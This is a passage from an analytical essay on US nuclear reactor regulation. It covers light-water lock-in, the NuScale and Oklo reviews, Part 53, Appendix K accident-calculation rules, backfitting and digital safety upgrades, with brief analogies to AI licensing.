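Before the NRC existed, the Atomic Energy Commission had been reviewing reactors since the 1950s, and it did not treat coolants other than water as a reason to refuse a permit. If anything, it was too welcoming. It gave the sodium-cooled Fermi 1 its permit despite the doubts of its own expert committee, and by 1961 its staff were reviewing a gas-cooled reactor at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania.

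Cowan also claims that light water was the inferior technology, which is harder to accept. He acknowledges that his reliability figures did not adjust for differences between national regulators, and that light water looks much better, though still behind heavy water, when each country counts as one observation. Early cost forecasts were also inconclusive. A 1954 review of cost studies put one type of light-water reactor at 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a cent), a fast breeder at 6.5, a second light-water type at 6.8 and a sodium-graphite reactor at 10.3. Its author warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might fall within the margin of error. Lock-in can explain why light water remained dominant whether or not it was the better technology.

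### Why nothing replaced it after 1975

Other designs stayed out of the American market for another four decades, and licensing is a more plausible explanation for this than an early lead alone. The NRC lists little past work on reactors with other coolants. In March 1983 the staff published a safety evaluation for the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, but Congress ended the project's funding later that year. Between 1989 and 1994 the staff completed preliminary evaluations of one gas-cooled and two sodium-cooled designs. A federal project for another advanced reactor began talks with the NRC in 2006, but these stopped in 2013.

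Most of these were early consultations that never became applications the NRC could grant or refuse. Developers may have decided not to apply because they expected licensing to be slow and expensive, or because they had no customers, and the list does not show how much each reason mattered. Utilities ordered no new light-water reactors for decades after 1978 either, so the lack of orders for sodium-cooled reactors needs no special explanation for most of that period.

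Licensing may have helped lock in light-water reactors. Every water-cooled plant the NRC approved added test data, accepted computer models and precedents that the next applicant could cite, while the first sodium-cooled applicant in a generation had few of these. On this view, the rules made it easier to keep choosing light water, though they weren't the reason it was first chosen. An AI licence could have a similar effect if officials wrote its requirements around whichever kind of model dominated at the time.

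### NuScale

Light-water reactor designs can also take years to approve. NuScale Power, an Oregon company, applied to certify a plant of up to twelve small light-water modules of 50 megawatts each. The NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Uprated NuScale SMR design gets US approval*. NuScale has said that preparing it took more than $500 million and two million hours of labour. The NRC's staff approved the design in 2020, and the NRC published the rule certifying it on 19 January 2023, nearly six years after the review began (Fortune, 2023).

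By then the company had moved on to a larger version. The NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review* shows that NuScale finished applying for approval of a plant with six 77-megawatt modules on 1 January 2023, 18 days before the rule on the smaller version came out. The change was commercial, since the new plant's total of 462 megawatts put it in the same size range as ordinary gas-fired plants (Clean Power Press, 2025). The design the NRC certified in 2023 was therefore already out of date as a product, and the certificate did not cover its replacement.

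NuScale's engineers had evidently kept improving the reactor throughout the review, but the approved version stayed the same. The company had to pay for a second review to get the improved design approved.

The regulator has a reasonable defence. NuScale chose to enlarge the module, and a reactor that produces about 50% more power needs a new safety analysis. The second review was also much faster. The NRC accepted the application in July 2023 and approved the design on 29 May 2025, which the NRC (2025) described as ahead of schedule and under budget. The new design drew partly on the certified one, so the staff did not have to start from nothing. Camacho (2025) reports in *NuScale secures NRC approval for second small reactor design* that the White House was also pressing them to speed up.

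The 70-month and 22-month totals are not quite comparable. At least two years of the 70 months came after the staff had approved the design, while the NRC turned it into a federal regulation. For the larger version, NuScale asked for a standard design approval, which involves no rulemaking. That approval binds the NRC's staff, but the commissioners and licensing judges can still disagree later. NuScale therefore got a current design approved sooner, but with a weaker guarantee.

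In November 2023 NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the company's best-known project, a plant that was to use the larger modules, saying that too few buyers had signed up for its electricity. The NRC had not yet approved those modules, and a faster approval might have reassured some buyers, but neither approval had much to do with the project's failure.

### Oklo

Oklo, a California startup, applied in March 2020 for a combined licence to build and run Aurora, a very small reactor in Idaho that would not use water as its coolant. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 without finding that Aurora was unsafe, though critics often cite the case as a regulator turning away an innovator.

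Part of the disagreement was about how much analysis such a small reactor needed. The nuclear industry and the Department of Energy had developed a procedure for advanced designs, the Licensing Modernization Project, that uses risk estimates to decide which accidents a company must plan for and which equipment needs special care. Oklo thought this was too complicated for Aurora and submitted a simpler analysis of assumed accidents. According to the National Academies, the NRC said it was prepared to evaluate the application on that basis. The NRC ended the review because Oklo had not adequately answered its requests for information, mainly about possible accidents at Aurora and the classification of its safety equipment.

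The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could apply again, and it told the NRC it would. The NRC has the stronger case on the denial itself, since an agency cannot find a reactor safe without knowing which accidents the reactor might have. Oklo's complaint is more persuasive about the uncertainty over how much evidence would be enough. An experienced light-water applicant can judge this from earlier applications, but Oklo had no close precedent and learned it through rounds of questions that it was paying for.

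### Part 53

Congress tried to fix the mismatch with the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law on 14 January 2019. The Act gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write rules that any type of reactor could use. The NRC aimed for general standards because adapting the light-water rules would have meant writing a separate set for each coolant and fuel, which the National Academies called a huge undertaking.

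The NRC lists a feasibility study of a similar licensing structure from December 2007, but the commissioners did not order the staff to write the new rule, Part 53, until October 2020. The agency first planned to finish by October 2024, then by July 2025. It published a proposal on 31 October 2024 and issued the final version on 25 March 2026. The final rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 30 March and took effect on 29 April. The NRC finished 21 months before the legal deadline, but a developer who needed the rule would have waited more than seven years after the law passed.

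The NRC (2026) announced that applicants under Part 53 no longer need exemptions from requirements based on light-water reactors. They propose their own measures of risk and show, mainly through probabilistic risk assessment, that the design meets them. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that Part 53 also lets a plant adjust its output automatically to match demand, which the older rules forbid. Manufacturers may load fuel at the factory, and companies may use analysis to set the number of licensed operators.

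Part 53 also makes it easier to build first and standardise later. The National Academies had suggested that a company license a demonstration plant, correct the design as problems came up during construction, and then ask the NRC to certify it. If a company does this under Part 53, the NRC's staff and expert committee are bound by their findings about the first plant. The commissioners and members of the public may still challenge those findings.

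Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned in 2018, before Congress acted, that a technology-neutral rule might not speed up approvals. They had good reason for doubt. Under a general standard, applicants no longer have to argue for exemptions, but they must still show how a new fuel behaves when it overheats. A broad standard can also leave more to argue about in each case.

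The NRC's draft analysis estimated that the rule would bring a modest net saving of about $28 million for a single applicant, counting costs to both the industry and the agency. That is less than a tenth of what the National Academies say an applicant spends on its own evidence. Nuclear Engineering International reports a more hopeful forecast from NRC officials, who expect reviews of 18 months or less and think the rule could halve the cost of an application. Saving $28 million would halve the cost only if an application cost $56 million, so the officials are either counting a small part of the total cost or expecting the rule to save far more than the draft analysis estimated.

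The 18-month target is also less impressive than it sounds, because the NRC already met it at Kemmerer under the old rules, even with exemptions to consider. That review was only for a construction permit, but it suggests that unsuitable rules don't necessarily make a review slow.

### How much of the freeze came from licensing

Before Kemmerer, the NRC had recently approved another reactor that does not use water as its coolant. In December 2023 it allowed Kairos Power to build Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt. By November 2026 the NRC had issued three construction permits for advanced reactors that year, but some may be for small light-water plants, which people in the industry often call advanced too.

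Part 53 cannot explain the permits for Hermes and Kemmerer, because both came before it took effect. Money is a more likely cause. The Department of Energy agreed in 2020 to share the cost of TerraPower's Kemmerer plant, and the company had a very rich backer. This is what we would expect from lock-in, since a rival technology needs someone to pay for its expensive first units, as the Navy did for light water. The NRC's attitude had also changed, which probably helped. Congress had told it to prepare for new designs, and it finished the Kemmerer review ahead of schedule.

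Licensing therefore had little to do with the original choice of light water, and it was probably a secondary reason why that choice lasted. Weak demand, the Navy's head start and the cost of any first-of-a-kind plant would have kept most alternatives out of the market even under a quick and sympathetic regulator. This judgment is least certain for small companies after about 2010, when investors became interested in new designs and the cost of assembling evidence could decide whether a project went ahead. Some of that cost was unavoidable, because a responsible developer would have had to test a new fuel even if no regulator had required it.

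Licensing is much more to blame for a narrower kind of freeze, which begins once a design is approved. NuScale could redesign its reactor at any time, but it could not sell the new version under the old certificate.

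## Safety analysis methods written into nuclear rules

NuScale's certificate fixed a design, but NRC regulations have also fixed the methods companies use to calculate whether a reactor would come through an accident safely. Researchers later found that much of the prescribed calculation was far too pessimistic and that a few parts were too optimistic. It took between 14 and 37 years for the regulations to allow other methods. This is the closest nuclear parallel to an AI law that names a particular evaluation. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that such specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage developers to tick boxes.

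A method can enter nuclear regulation through a rule or through guidance. A rule binds every company it covers, and a company needs an exemption to depart from it. To change a rule, the NRC normally has to publish a proposal, answer public comments and get its commissioners' approval. Guidance describes an approach that the NRC's staff will accept, but a company may propose a different approach if it can defend that choice.

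For maintenance, the NRC put the requirement in a rule and the method in guidance. A July 1999 amendment requires plants to assess and manage any extra risk that maintenance work creates, and the guidance endorses an industry guideline for doing so. According to the NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), the requirement did not take effect until November 2000 because the guidance had to be ready first, but the agency could later accept a better method without changing the rule. For emergency cooling, the NRC's predecessor had put the method in the rule itself.

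### Calculating a loss of coolant

The fuel in a light-water reactor sits in thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. If a large pipe broke, the cooling water would flash to steam and rush out. The chain reaction would stop, but radioactive atoms in the fuel would keep giving off heat, so pumps would have to get emergency water to the core before the cladding got too hot. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat and leaves the cladding brittle.

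Nobody could test emergency cooling after a pipe break on a full-size power plant. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, steam carried the emergency water out through the break before it could cool the mock core. After long hearings, the Atomic Energy Commission issued a rule in January 1974 that set limits on the outcome of such an accident. The best-known limit is that the fuel cladding must stay at or below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The rule also limits how much of the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen may form, and it requires the core to keep a shape that water can cool.

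Those limits apply to a calculated temperature, and an attachment called Appendix K prescribed much of the calculation. With the limits alone, the rule would have been performance-based.

Engineers had to calculate decay heat, the heat that radioactive atoms give off after shutdown, by multiplying the figures in a proposed 1971 industry standard by 1.2. They also had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its licensed power. Because decay heat is proportional to earlier power, the two steps together put it 22.4 percent above the standard's figure for a plant at its licensed power (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224).

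For some breaks, engineers also had to assume that all the emergency water arriving early in the accident was lost. They had to assume the most damaging single failure of the cooling equipment. If water refilled the core at less than an inch per second, they could count only on steam to cool the fuel. These pessimistic assumptions were meant to cover gaps in the data at the time, according to the NRC's *Statistical Methods for ECCS Analysis*.

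Experiments gradually filled many of the gaps. They suggested that Appendix K overstated the peak cladding temperature by hundreds of degrees. A full-scale test of emergency water bypassing the core, the problem seen in Idaho, showed more margin than researchers had expected from the small-scale tests.

Appendix K made some model features compulsory and listed others only as acceptable. By November 1983 the NRC's staff was confident enough to start allowing realistic models in place of the features that were only acceptable, according to *Revision of Appendix K to Title 10, Part 50* (Travers, 1999). The compulsory features, including the 1.2 multiplier, could not be replaced without a new rule.

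The new rule came in September 1988, fourteen years after the original and nearly five after the staff's first step. As the NRC explained in the Federal Register (1988), a company could now use a realistic model if it compared the model with experiments, estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. The agency treated 95 percent as high enough. If, for example, a realistic calculation puts the most likely peak at 1,500°F, with a 95 percent chance that the true peak is below 1,750°F, the plant passes with 450 degrees to spare under the 2,200°F limit. Under Appendix K, the same plant might come out at 2,150°F and have almost no room to raise its power.

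The 1988 rule left the old calculation in place. The NRC had asked whether to phase out Appendix K, and 17 of the 21 respondents wanted to keep it indefinitely. The agency agreed. In 2000 most plants still relied on Appendix K. A utility had little reason to pay for a new analysis unless the old one was limiting its plant's operation. The eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, the government's online text of the regulation, still listed the 1971 decay-heat figures, a 1962 equation for the reaction between zirconium and steam, and a 1965 model of flow through a broken pipe in August 2026.

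One of the listed formulas, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, turned out to be dangerously optimistic under some conditions. Engineers used it to estimate how well steam and water carry heat away from the fuel, and it could overstate the cooling. The NRC removed it from the list in 1988 but let plants with approved models keep using it, because those models were still very pessimistic overall. A company had to stop relying on the faulty part only if it changed its model in a way that lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more.

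The NRC's reasoning was sound for any single plant, but it gave companies a reason not to make their old models more realistic, because doing so might require them to correct a known error they could otherwise keep.

### A better meter that earned nothing

The 102 percent assumption remained compulsory after the rest of the calculation no longer was, and it shows how a fixed number affects operators who can measure more accurately. Operators calculate a reactor's power from the heat it delivers, which depends on the flow of water into the steam generators or reactor. Most plants measured that flow from the pressure drop across a narrowed section of pipe. This measurement had some error, so a plant that believed it was at full power might be slightly above it.

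In the late 1990s, the owner of Comanche Peak, a two-reactor plant in Texas, wanted credit for a more accurate device, which times how long ultrasound pulses take to cross the water. Oil, chemical and hydroelectric plants had already used the technology for several years.

A reactor licensed to produce 3,000 megawatts of heat might have emergency cooling that passes the safety analysis only up to 3,060 megawatts. With a meter accurate to 1 percent, the plant could run at about 3,030 megawatts and its true power would still be no more than 3,060. But under Appendix K, a licence for 3,030 megawatts required an analysis at 102 percent of that, or about 3,091 megawatts, which this plant would fail. The plant therefore could not raise its output, however accurate its new meter was.

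The NRC searched the 1974 rule, the decision behind it and three documents from the hearings, but could not find the reason for the 2 percent margin. One of the hearing documents, a 1973 staff statement, tied the margin to errors in measuring power but did not explain why it should be 2 percent. The rule itself said the margin was for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", so anyone arguing for a smaller margin first had to guess whether it covered anything else. The NRC concluded that it probably did not.

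The margin also mattered little to safety. The NRC expected a 1 percent change in power to change the peak cladding temperature by about 15°F, so the whole margin accounted for roughly 30°F in a calculation that already overestimated the temperature by hundreds of degrees.

The NRC gave Comanche Peak an exemption in 1999 and that September allowed one of the plant's reactors to raise its power by 1 percent. To avoid a stream of similar requests, the agency changed the rule for everyone. The staff had told the commissioners of its plan in October 1998, and the change took effect on 31 July 2000. Once someone had asked, the process took less than two years, but by then the number in the rule had stood for 26 years.

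The NRC (2000) announced that the change could allow power increases, usually of about 1 percent. Travers (2000) estimated in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models"* that such an increase was worth $1 million to $2.7 million a year for a typical reactor. Over the 17 years that the average reactor had left on its licence, the savings would be $9.8 million to $26 million in 1999 dollars. But the supporting analyses would cost about $5 million and changes to the plant another $5 million to $10 million, so an owner with savings at the low end would not have recovered its money. The old rule had therefore blocked an improvement that would have been profitable at only some plants.

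A fixed margin can also leave an inaccurate instrument undetected. Before 2000, Appendix K set a 2 percent margin for error in a plant's power measurement but did not require the plant to show that its error was that small. A plant whose error was 3 percent could have done the prescribed calculation correctly and still have been running above the power it had analysed. The NRC reminded licensees in 2000 that they had to act if they found such an error, for instance by reducing power.

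### The assumed radioactive release

A second calculation estimates how much radioactive material would be available to leak out after the fuel has failed. In March 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission published an example of this calculation in a report, TID-14844. The report assumed that a major accident would immediately release all of the core's noble gases (such as xenon), half of its iodine and 1 percent of its solid radioactive material into the containment building. Half of the released iodine would then stick to surfaces inside. There was little experimental evidence on how melting fuel behaves, and the report was meant only to help officials decide how far a reactor should be from where people live.

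The siting rule of the same year mentioned the report in a note, as a point of departure. Over time, designers and reviewers used its figures not only to set distances but also to specify filters, how fast the valves that seal the containment building must close, and how much radiation the equipment inside must withstand. A design that assumes an instantaneous release needs valves that close very quickly, whether or not a real accident would happen that way.

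The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was the first real test of these assumptions at an American commercial plant. Much of the core melted and a large quantity of noble gases escaped, but most of the iodine stayed in the water and very little got out. In 1995 the NRC published new estimates in which the release develops over hours and nearly all the iodine is in water-soluble particles of caesium iodide rather than a gas. It allowed existing plants to adopt these estimates in December 1999, 20 years after the accident and 37 years after the original figures.

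In the new figures for a pressurised-water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, the early release of iodine fell from 50 percent of the iodine in the core to 40 percent. The figure for caesium, which the 1962 report had counted among the solids, rose from 1 percent to 30 percent. Caesium matters less than iodine for the dose in the first hours but more for lasting contamination. The old assumption was considered pessimistic, yet it had understated the release of one of the most important materials.

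### Estimating risk

The cooling and release calculations start by assuming that a serious accident has happened. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely such an accident is. An analyst starts with an event such as a broken pipe, lists the systems that should respond, and works out how each combination of successes and failures would end. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, they would happen together once in a million years on average. If the break also floods the pump room, they aren't independent, and the true risk could be far higher.

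The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, directed by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first attempt to do this for whole power plants. According to its executive summary, reactor accidents were less likely than fires, toxic releases, plane crashes and natural disasters, and would do less harm. Critics objected, and in 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the general method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The NRC withdrew its approval of the executive summary in January 1979.

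The study's methods had already lost much of their public standing when the Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. Longstreth and colleagues note that, according to later analysis, the study had correctly identified the type of risk behind the accident. It had also been right that the health effects would probably not be serious.

The NRC began to apply PRA around 1975 but was slow to give it a formal place in regulation. Congress's audit agency praised the NRC for accepting PRA but warned against basing decisions mainly on its results, because there was too little data on how often equipment failed. A 1991 regulation used risk estimates, and in 1995, 20 years after the study, the commissioners issued a policy statement that encouraged their general use.

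Some of the resistance came from a controversy in the mid-1990s over the Millstone plant in Connecticut, whose refuelling practices did not match its licence. The controversy put pressure on the NRC to enforce every rule to the letter. The agency's inspector general complained in 1997 that this had directed attention to matters of little importance for safety. The same office asked why the risk-based approach had not yet lowered costs or made plants safer, but advised the NRC to continue with it. In 2000 the NRC introduced an inspection system that relied on risk estimates throughout. Applicants under Part 53 now rely mainly on PRA.

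This freeze was milder than the one in Appendix K, because companies were free to use PRA. But a company that used PRA to show that a requirement did little for safety usually still had to meet it, so the analysis was an extra expense with an uncertain return.

### Why a regulator might want a fixed method

Appendix K was deliberately pessimistic. In 1988 one commenter told the NRC that there was nothing wrong with large margins and the agency was relaxing them only to save money. The commenter cited a 1975 internal General Electric study, the Reed Report, which had found that engineers poorly understood a loss of coolant and that safety margins were small. The NRC replied that many of the report's conclusions had been valid when it was written, and that the large margins had "served the public well in 1974".

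That exchange strongly supports the original rule. If a major reactor manufacturer privately doubted its own margins, a regulator that waited for realistic models would have licensed plants on guesswork in the meantime. The commission could not tell which assumptions mattered most, so it made nearly all of them severe.

A shared method also makes the regulator's work easier. In 1988 the NRC expected to spend about one staff-year reviewing each new realistic model. It also developed its own method for estimating uncertainty to check the companies' work. When every company uses the same assumptions, a reviewer can compare plants and concentrate on whether each company did the calculation correctly.

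The best defence of writing methods into the rules is that a company that wants more output from its plant has a reason to prefer whichever method calculates the lowest temperature. When the NRC asked for comments on changing the 102 percent rule in late 1999, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, proposed letting companies offset power measurement uncertainty above 2 percent against pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in Appendix K. The NRC refused to let anyone use the appendix "piecemeal". A company could use the whole prescribed method or do a full realistic analysis, which has to account for uncertainty in every direction.

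The agency took the same position on errors in a company's model. When a company finds errors, it adds up their sizes without letting one cancel another. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 40°F and another lowers it by 40°F, the total is 80°F, and the company must report to the NRC within 30 days. Two large errors are a sign that the model is unreliable, even if they happen to cancel. One commenter had wanted to count only the net change, which would be zero in this example.

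These arguments justify fixing a method at the start and making it hard to pick and choose, but not keeping it mandatory after the evidence has changed. The NRC's 1988 solution made the fixed method optional and demanded more evidence from anyone who didn't use it.

### How much longer a rule lasts than guidance

Appendix K allows an unusually direct comparison because it contained both compulsory features and merely acceptable ones. In 1983, the same staff, with the same research, could start relaxing the acceptable features at once, but the compulsory ones stayed until 1988. Writing a feature into the rule as a requirement therefore delayed its relaxation by about five years. By 1988, most General Electric plants could already get relief through a model approved under the 1983 policy. Westinghouse, which had 47 operating plants, told the NRC that the accident calculation limited most of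 them.

The 102 percent figure appeared in guidance as well as in Appendix K. The staff's review manual used it in 13 places, and in eight of them a company could justify a smaller figure. In the other five the manual gave no alternative, although a company could still argue for one. A company needed an exemption only to use a smaller figure than the one in Appendix K.

Changing that figure took little work. Travers estimated about one staff-year for the rule and less than half a staff-year for the related guidance. The staff had also considered making every plant justify its own margin, which might have exposed poor instruments. They rejected the idea because it would have imposed a new requirement on plants that were content with 2 percent, and the NRC's limits on backfits did not allow that without a safety reason. Those limits, which protect companies from new demands, thus helped preserve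 the old number.

Putting a method in guidance makes it easier to replace, but guidance alone is not enough, because somebody still needs a reason to replace it. The siting rule offered the 1962 release figures only as a starting point, yet they lasted longer than anything in Appendix K. Once companies had built plants around the figures and reviewers had grown used to them, an applicant who proposed something else would have had to defend it alone.

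In 2026 the NRC proposed a further step as part of a broad overhaul ordered by the White House. The overhaul was still a proposal in September (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Companies could change some analysis methods without NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for testing their models and measuring the uncertainty, according to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. The NRC would then approve how a company checks its methods instead of each method. This would make updates much faster but leave the company to guard against its own preference for convenient answers.

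### Whether the delays harmed safety

Most of the measurable loss was financial. The NRC estimated in 1988 that the old cooling calculation cost some plants several million dollars a year in fuel and operating expenses. A plant that could raise its power by 5 percent under the new rule stood to save between $18 million and $127 million over its remaining life. The agency judged that the choice of method had little effect on public risk because a large pipe break is very unlikely. It had an interest in reaching that judgment, since it was defending a looser rule. By the same reasoning, though, the years of delay also did little direct harm.

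Too much caution about one accident sometimes reduced protection against another. Neutrons from the core slowly make a reactor's steel vessel brittle, and a brittle vessel could crack if cold water suddenly hit it while it was under pressure. Fuel designers can protect the vessel by shifting power away from the edge of the core, but this raises peak power elsewhere in the core, which the limits from Appendix K discouraged. The NRC expected the 1988 rule to give designers more room to make this shift. It also acknowledged that plants might instead use that room to install less cooling equipment, so the net effect would differ from plant to plant.

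The prescribed calculation probably did more serious harm by diverting engineers' attention. The largest pipe break usually set a plant's limits, so companies had less reason to study small leaks in detail, although small leaks are more likely. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and the reactor slowly lost water while the operators misread what was happening. Afterwards the NRC told the industry to make its models of small breaks more realistic. No one can know whether earlier work on small leaks, or more trust in the Reactor Safety Study, would have prevented the accident. But that study, which ranked accidents by likelihood, had drawn attention to small leaks four years earlier, and the rules gave plants little reason to follow it up.

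Delay is hardest to excuse when new evidence calls for a stricter rule. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* explains that the agency proposed new cladding limits in 2014 because research had found additional ways in which cladding can become brittle during a loss of coolant. The agency had started the process in 2008. Most plants' calculations had hundreds of degrees of margin, which probably kept the older limits from being dangerous in practice. The pessimistic assumptions of 1974 thus still protected plants 40 years later, against a problem that was unknown when the assumptions were made.

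## Changing a reactor after it has been approved

American reactors can run for 60 years or more, and in that time both their owners and the NRC will want to change them. The NRC's 2014 cladding proposal, for example, applied to plants it had already licensed. More often the owner wants the change, because a part has worn out or a better one is available. Different rules govern the two cases, and together they can block a modest safety improvement, because the owner has little reason to request it and the NRC cannot justify ordering it.

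### When the owner wants a change

Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations sets out when an owner may depart from the plant's safety analysis report without asking first. As the text in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* lays out, the owner starts by deciding whether the change affects a function that the plant's design relies on, the way the plant performs that function, or the analysis showing that it will work. If so, and if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications alone, the owner checks it against eight criteria. The owner needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of these things:

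- make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
- make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding
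- depart from the report's method of evaluation

The allowance for minimal increases dates from a 1999 rewrite of the rule, published in the Federal Register. Under the older test, almost any increase in the chance of an accident could require an amendment.

A safer part can still fail this test if it introduces a new hazard. Suppose a new valve sticks a tenth as often as the old one but can also open without a command, which the old one could not. The owner cannot offset the small new hazard with the large gain, because the eight criteria apply separately and improvements don't count under any of them. The two criteria about new possibilities also don't include the words "more than minimal". But guidance lets an owner disregard a new possibility if the owner can show that it is remote enough.

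The criterion on methods is lopsided too. An owner may change part of an approved calculation without the NRC's approval if the results are more pessimistic or essentially the same. If a more accurate calculation shows more safety margin than the old one, the owner generally needs approval to use it.

### When the regulator wants a change

Section 50.109, the backfit rule, limits what the NRC can demand of a plant after approving it. The rule was partly a response to the shifting requirements of the 1970s. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that utilities and the NRC could not agree on what counted as a backfit. It wanted a precise definition and a designated official to approve each new demand based on a documented analysis.

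eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* defines backfits to include plant changes that result from new staff interpretations as well as new regulations. To impose a backfit, the NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the costs, including the plant's lost output during installation.

That test can be hard to meet when a plant is already fairly safe. Suppose a device would halve the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000. The expected saving is $50 billion × 0.000005, or $250,000 a year, and $7.5 million over 30 years without discounting. If the device and the shutdown to install it cost $10 million, the cost exceeds the benefit. The NRC may also weigh factors that are hard to price, so it doesn't always decide by this arithmetic alone.

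The cost test does not apply if the plant needs the change to comply with existing requirements, if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate. The NRC added the cost test in 1985 to an older rule that required only a substantial increase in protection. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. The commissioners adopted a revised rule in 1988, and the NRC (1998) said it had not changed substantially since.

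The NRC must order any change that adequate protection requires, regardless of cost, but it has to justify the cost of anything beyond that. A great deal therefore depends on what it counts as adequate.

### One software fault in every channel

Digital controls illustrate both the reasons for this caution and its drawbacks. A reactor's protection system compares readings such as pressure and temperature with set limits, and shuts the reactor down if any reading crosses its limit. It has several redundant channels, often four, so that one broken sensor or circuit does not disable it. Most American plants started with analogue channels, made of relays and electronic circuits without software.

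Digital channels can check themselves continuously and need less manual testing. But if all four run the same program, one error could disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Europe lost its first Ariane 5 rocket this way in 1996. The main and backup guidance computers ran the same software and shut down on the same error within a tenth of a second of each other.

A simplified calculation shows why this worry is hard to settle. Suppose each analogue channel has a 1 percent chance of being out of order when the plant needs it, and the system works as long as two of the four channels do. If the channels fail independently, the chance that three or more are out at once is about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million. Digital channels that fail a tenth as often would cut this to four in a billion. But the digital system is safer only if the chance of a shared software error disabling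 all four channels is below about four in a million. To show that by testing, with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 3/0.000004, or 750,000, realistic trials without a failure.

The comparison overstates the reliability of the old equipment, because redundant hardware can also share weaknesses. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown breakers at Salem 1, in New Jersey, failed twice within four days, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Poor maintenance had affected both of the redundant breakers. If errors like that disable an analogue system once in 10,000 demands, the software only has to fail less often than that, and about 30,000 trials would be enough to show that it does.

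In 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy that did not require an estimate of s. An applicant had to assume that a shared fault had disabled the digital system, then work through each accident in the safety analysis using realistic calculations. If the fault took away a necessary safety function, the plant needed another way to perform that function, one the same fault was unlikely to affect. The control room also needed separate displays and manual controls.

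This policy was reasonable for a regulator with no good estimate of s, because a separate backup is useful whether software errors are common or rare. But an owner replacing an old analogue system might have to buy, license and maintain a second system. The policy also gave people little reward for finding better ways to write or test the software.

### From Oconee to Limerick

Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, was the first to replace its main protection system with a digital one. Duke Energy filed an application in 2005, withdrew it, filed another in January 2008 and got approval two years later. It installed the equipment between 2011 and 2013.

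Other owners were slow to follow. At a July 2016 meeting documented by the NRC (2016), Gary Mignogna, chief executive at AREVA, which supplied Oconee's system, said every American site had installed digital equipment in systems not classed as safety-related, such as turbine controls. But he said only three American units had digital protection systems, compared with dozens abroad.

This contrast is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that licensing held back upgrades, since the same owners were willing to use digital equipment where they could install it more easily. Owners would probably have replaced turbine controls first under any regulator, because better controls prevent lost output, while a protection system rarely has to act. Some of the foreign systems were also in new plants, which had no working analogue equipment to keep.

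In May 2023 the commissioners broadened the 1993 policy. An applicant may now use risk estimates to show that a shared fault matters little for a particular function, and may propose safeguards other than a separate backup. Applicants may still use the older approach.

Constellation applied in September 2022 for a digital safety upgrade at its two-reactor Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC (2026) announced its approval more than three years later, on 5 January 2026. The NRC describes Limerick as the first operating plant it has allowed to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* calls this the first large-scale digital safety upgrade at an operating American plant, but Oconee's came earlier.

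*I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) describes a new protection system for the Limerick nuclear plant, with a diverse backup that runs on a different digital platform and can perform many of the same functions. The plant will install the equipment in phases, adding the digital control rooms during refuelling outages. Much of the American reactor fleet still relies on analogue controls.

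Schumacher, a senior engineer on the project, also gives an illustrative business case, which does not use the owner's actual figures. In it, the capital cost for two units is $70 million to $120 million, the direct savings are more than $4 million a year, and the payback period is 12 to 15 years. Constellation's announced cost is $167 million, which may cover more work. Limerick's licences run until 2044 and 2049, but a plant with ten years left would lose money on these figures.

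### Whether the delay made plants less safe

The evidence on this is indirect. Mignogna said that digital turbine and feedwater controls had made plants more reliable and reduced unplanned shutdowns. Fewer unplanned shutdowns improve safety because each one puts demands on the protection system. But every site already had such controls by 2016, so this benefit is weak evidence of what plants lost by keeping analogue protection systems.

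The Salem figures give a rough upper limit on the safety benefit of replacing an analogue system. If the system fails once in 10,000 demands and a plant needs it once a year, a perfect replacement would prevent one failure per reactor every 10,000 years, or roughly one a century across a fleet of about 95 reactors. Most such failures would not melt any fuel, because operators and backup equipment could still shut the reactor down. By this estimate, the delay probably harmed owners, through higher maintenance costs, more than it harmed public safety, although the balance could shift as analogue parts age and spares become scarce.

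### Waiting for better fuel

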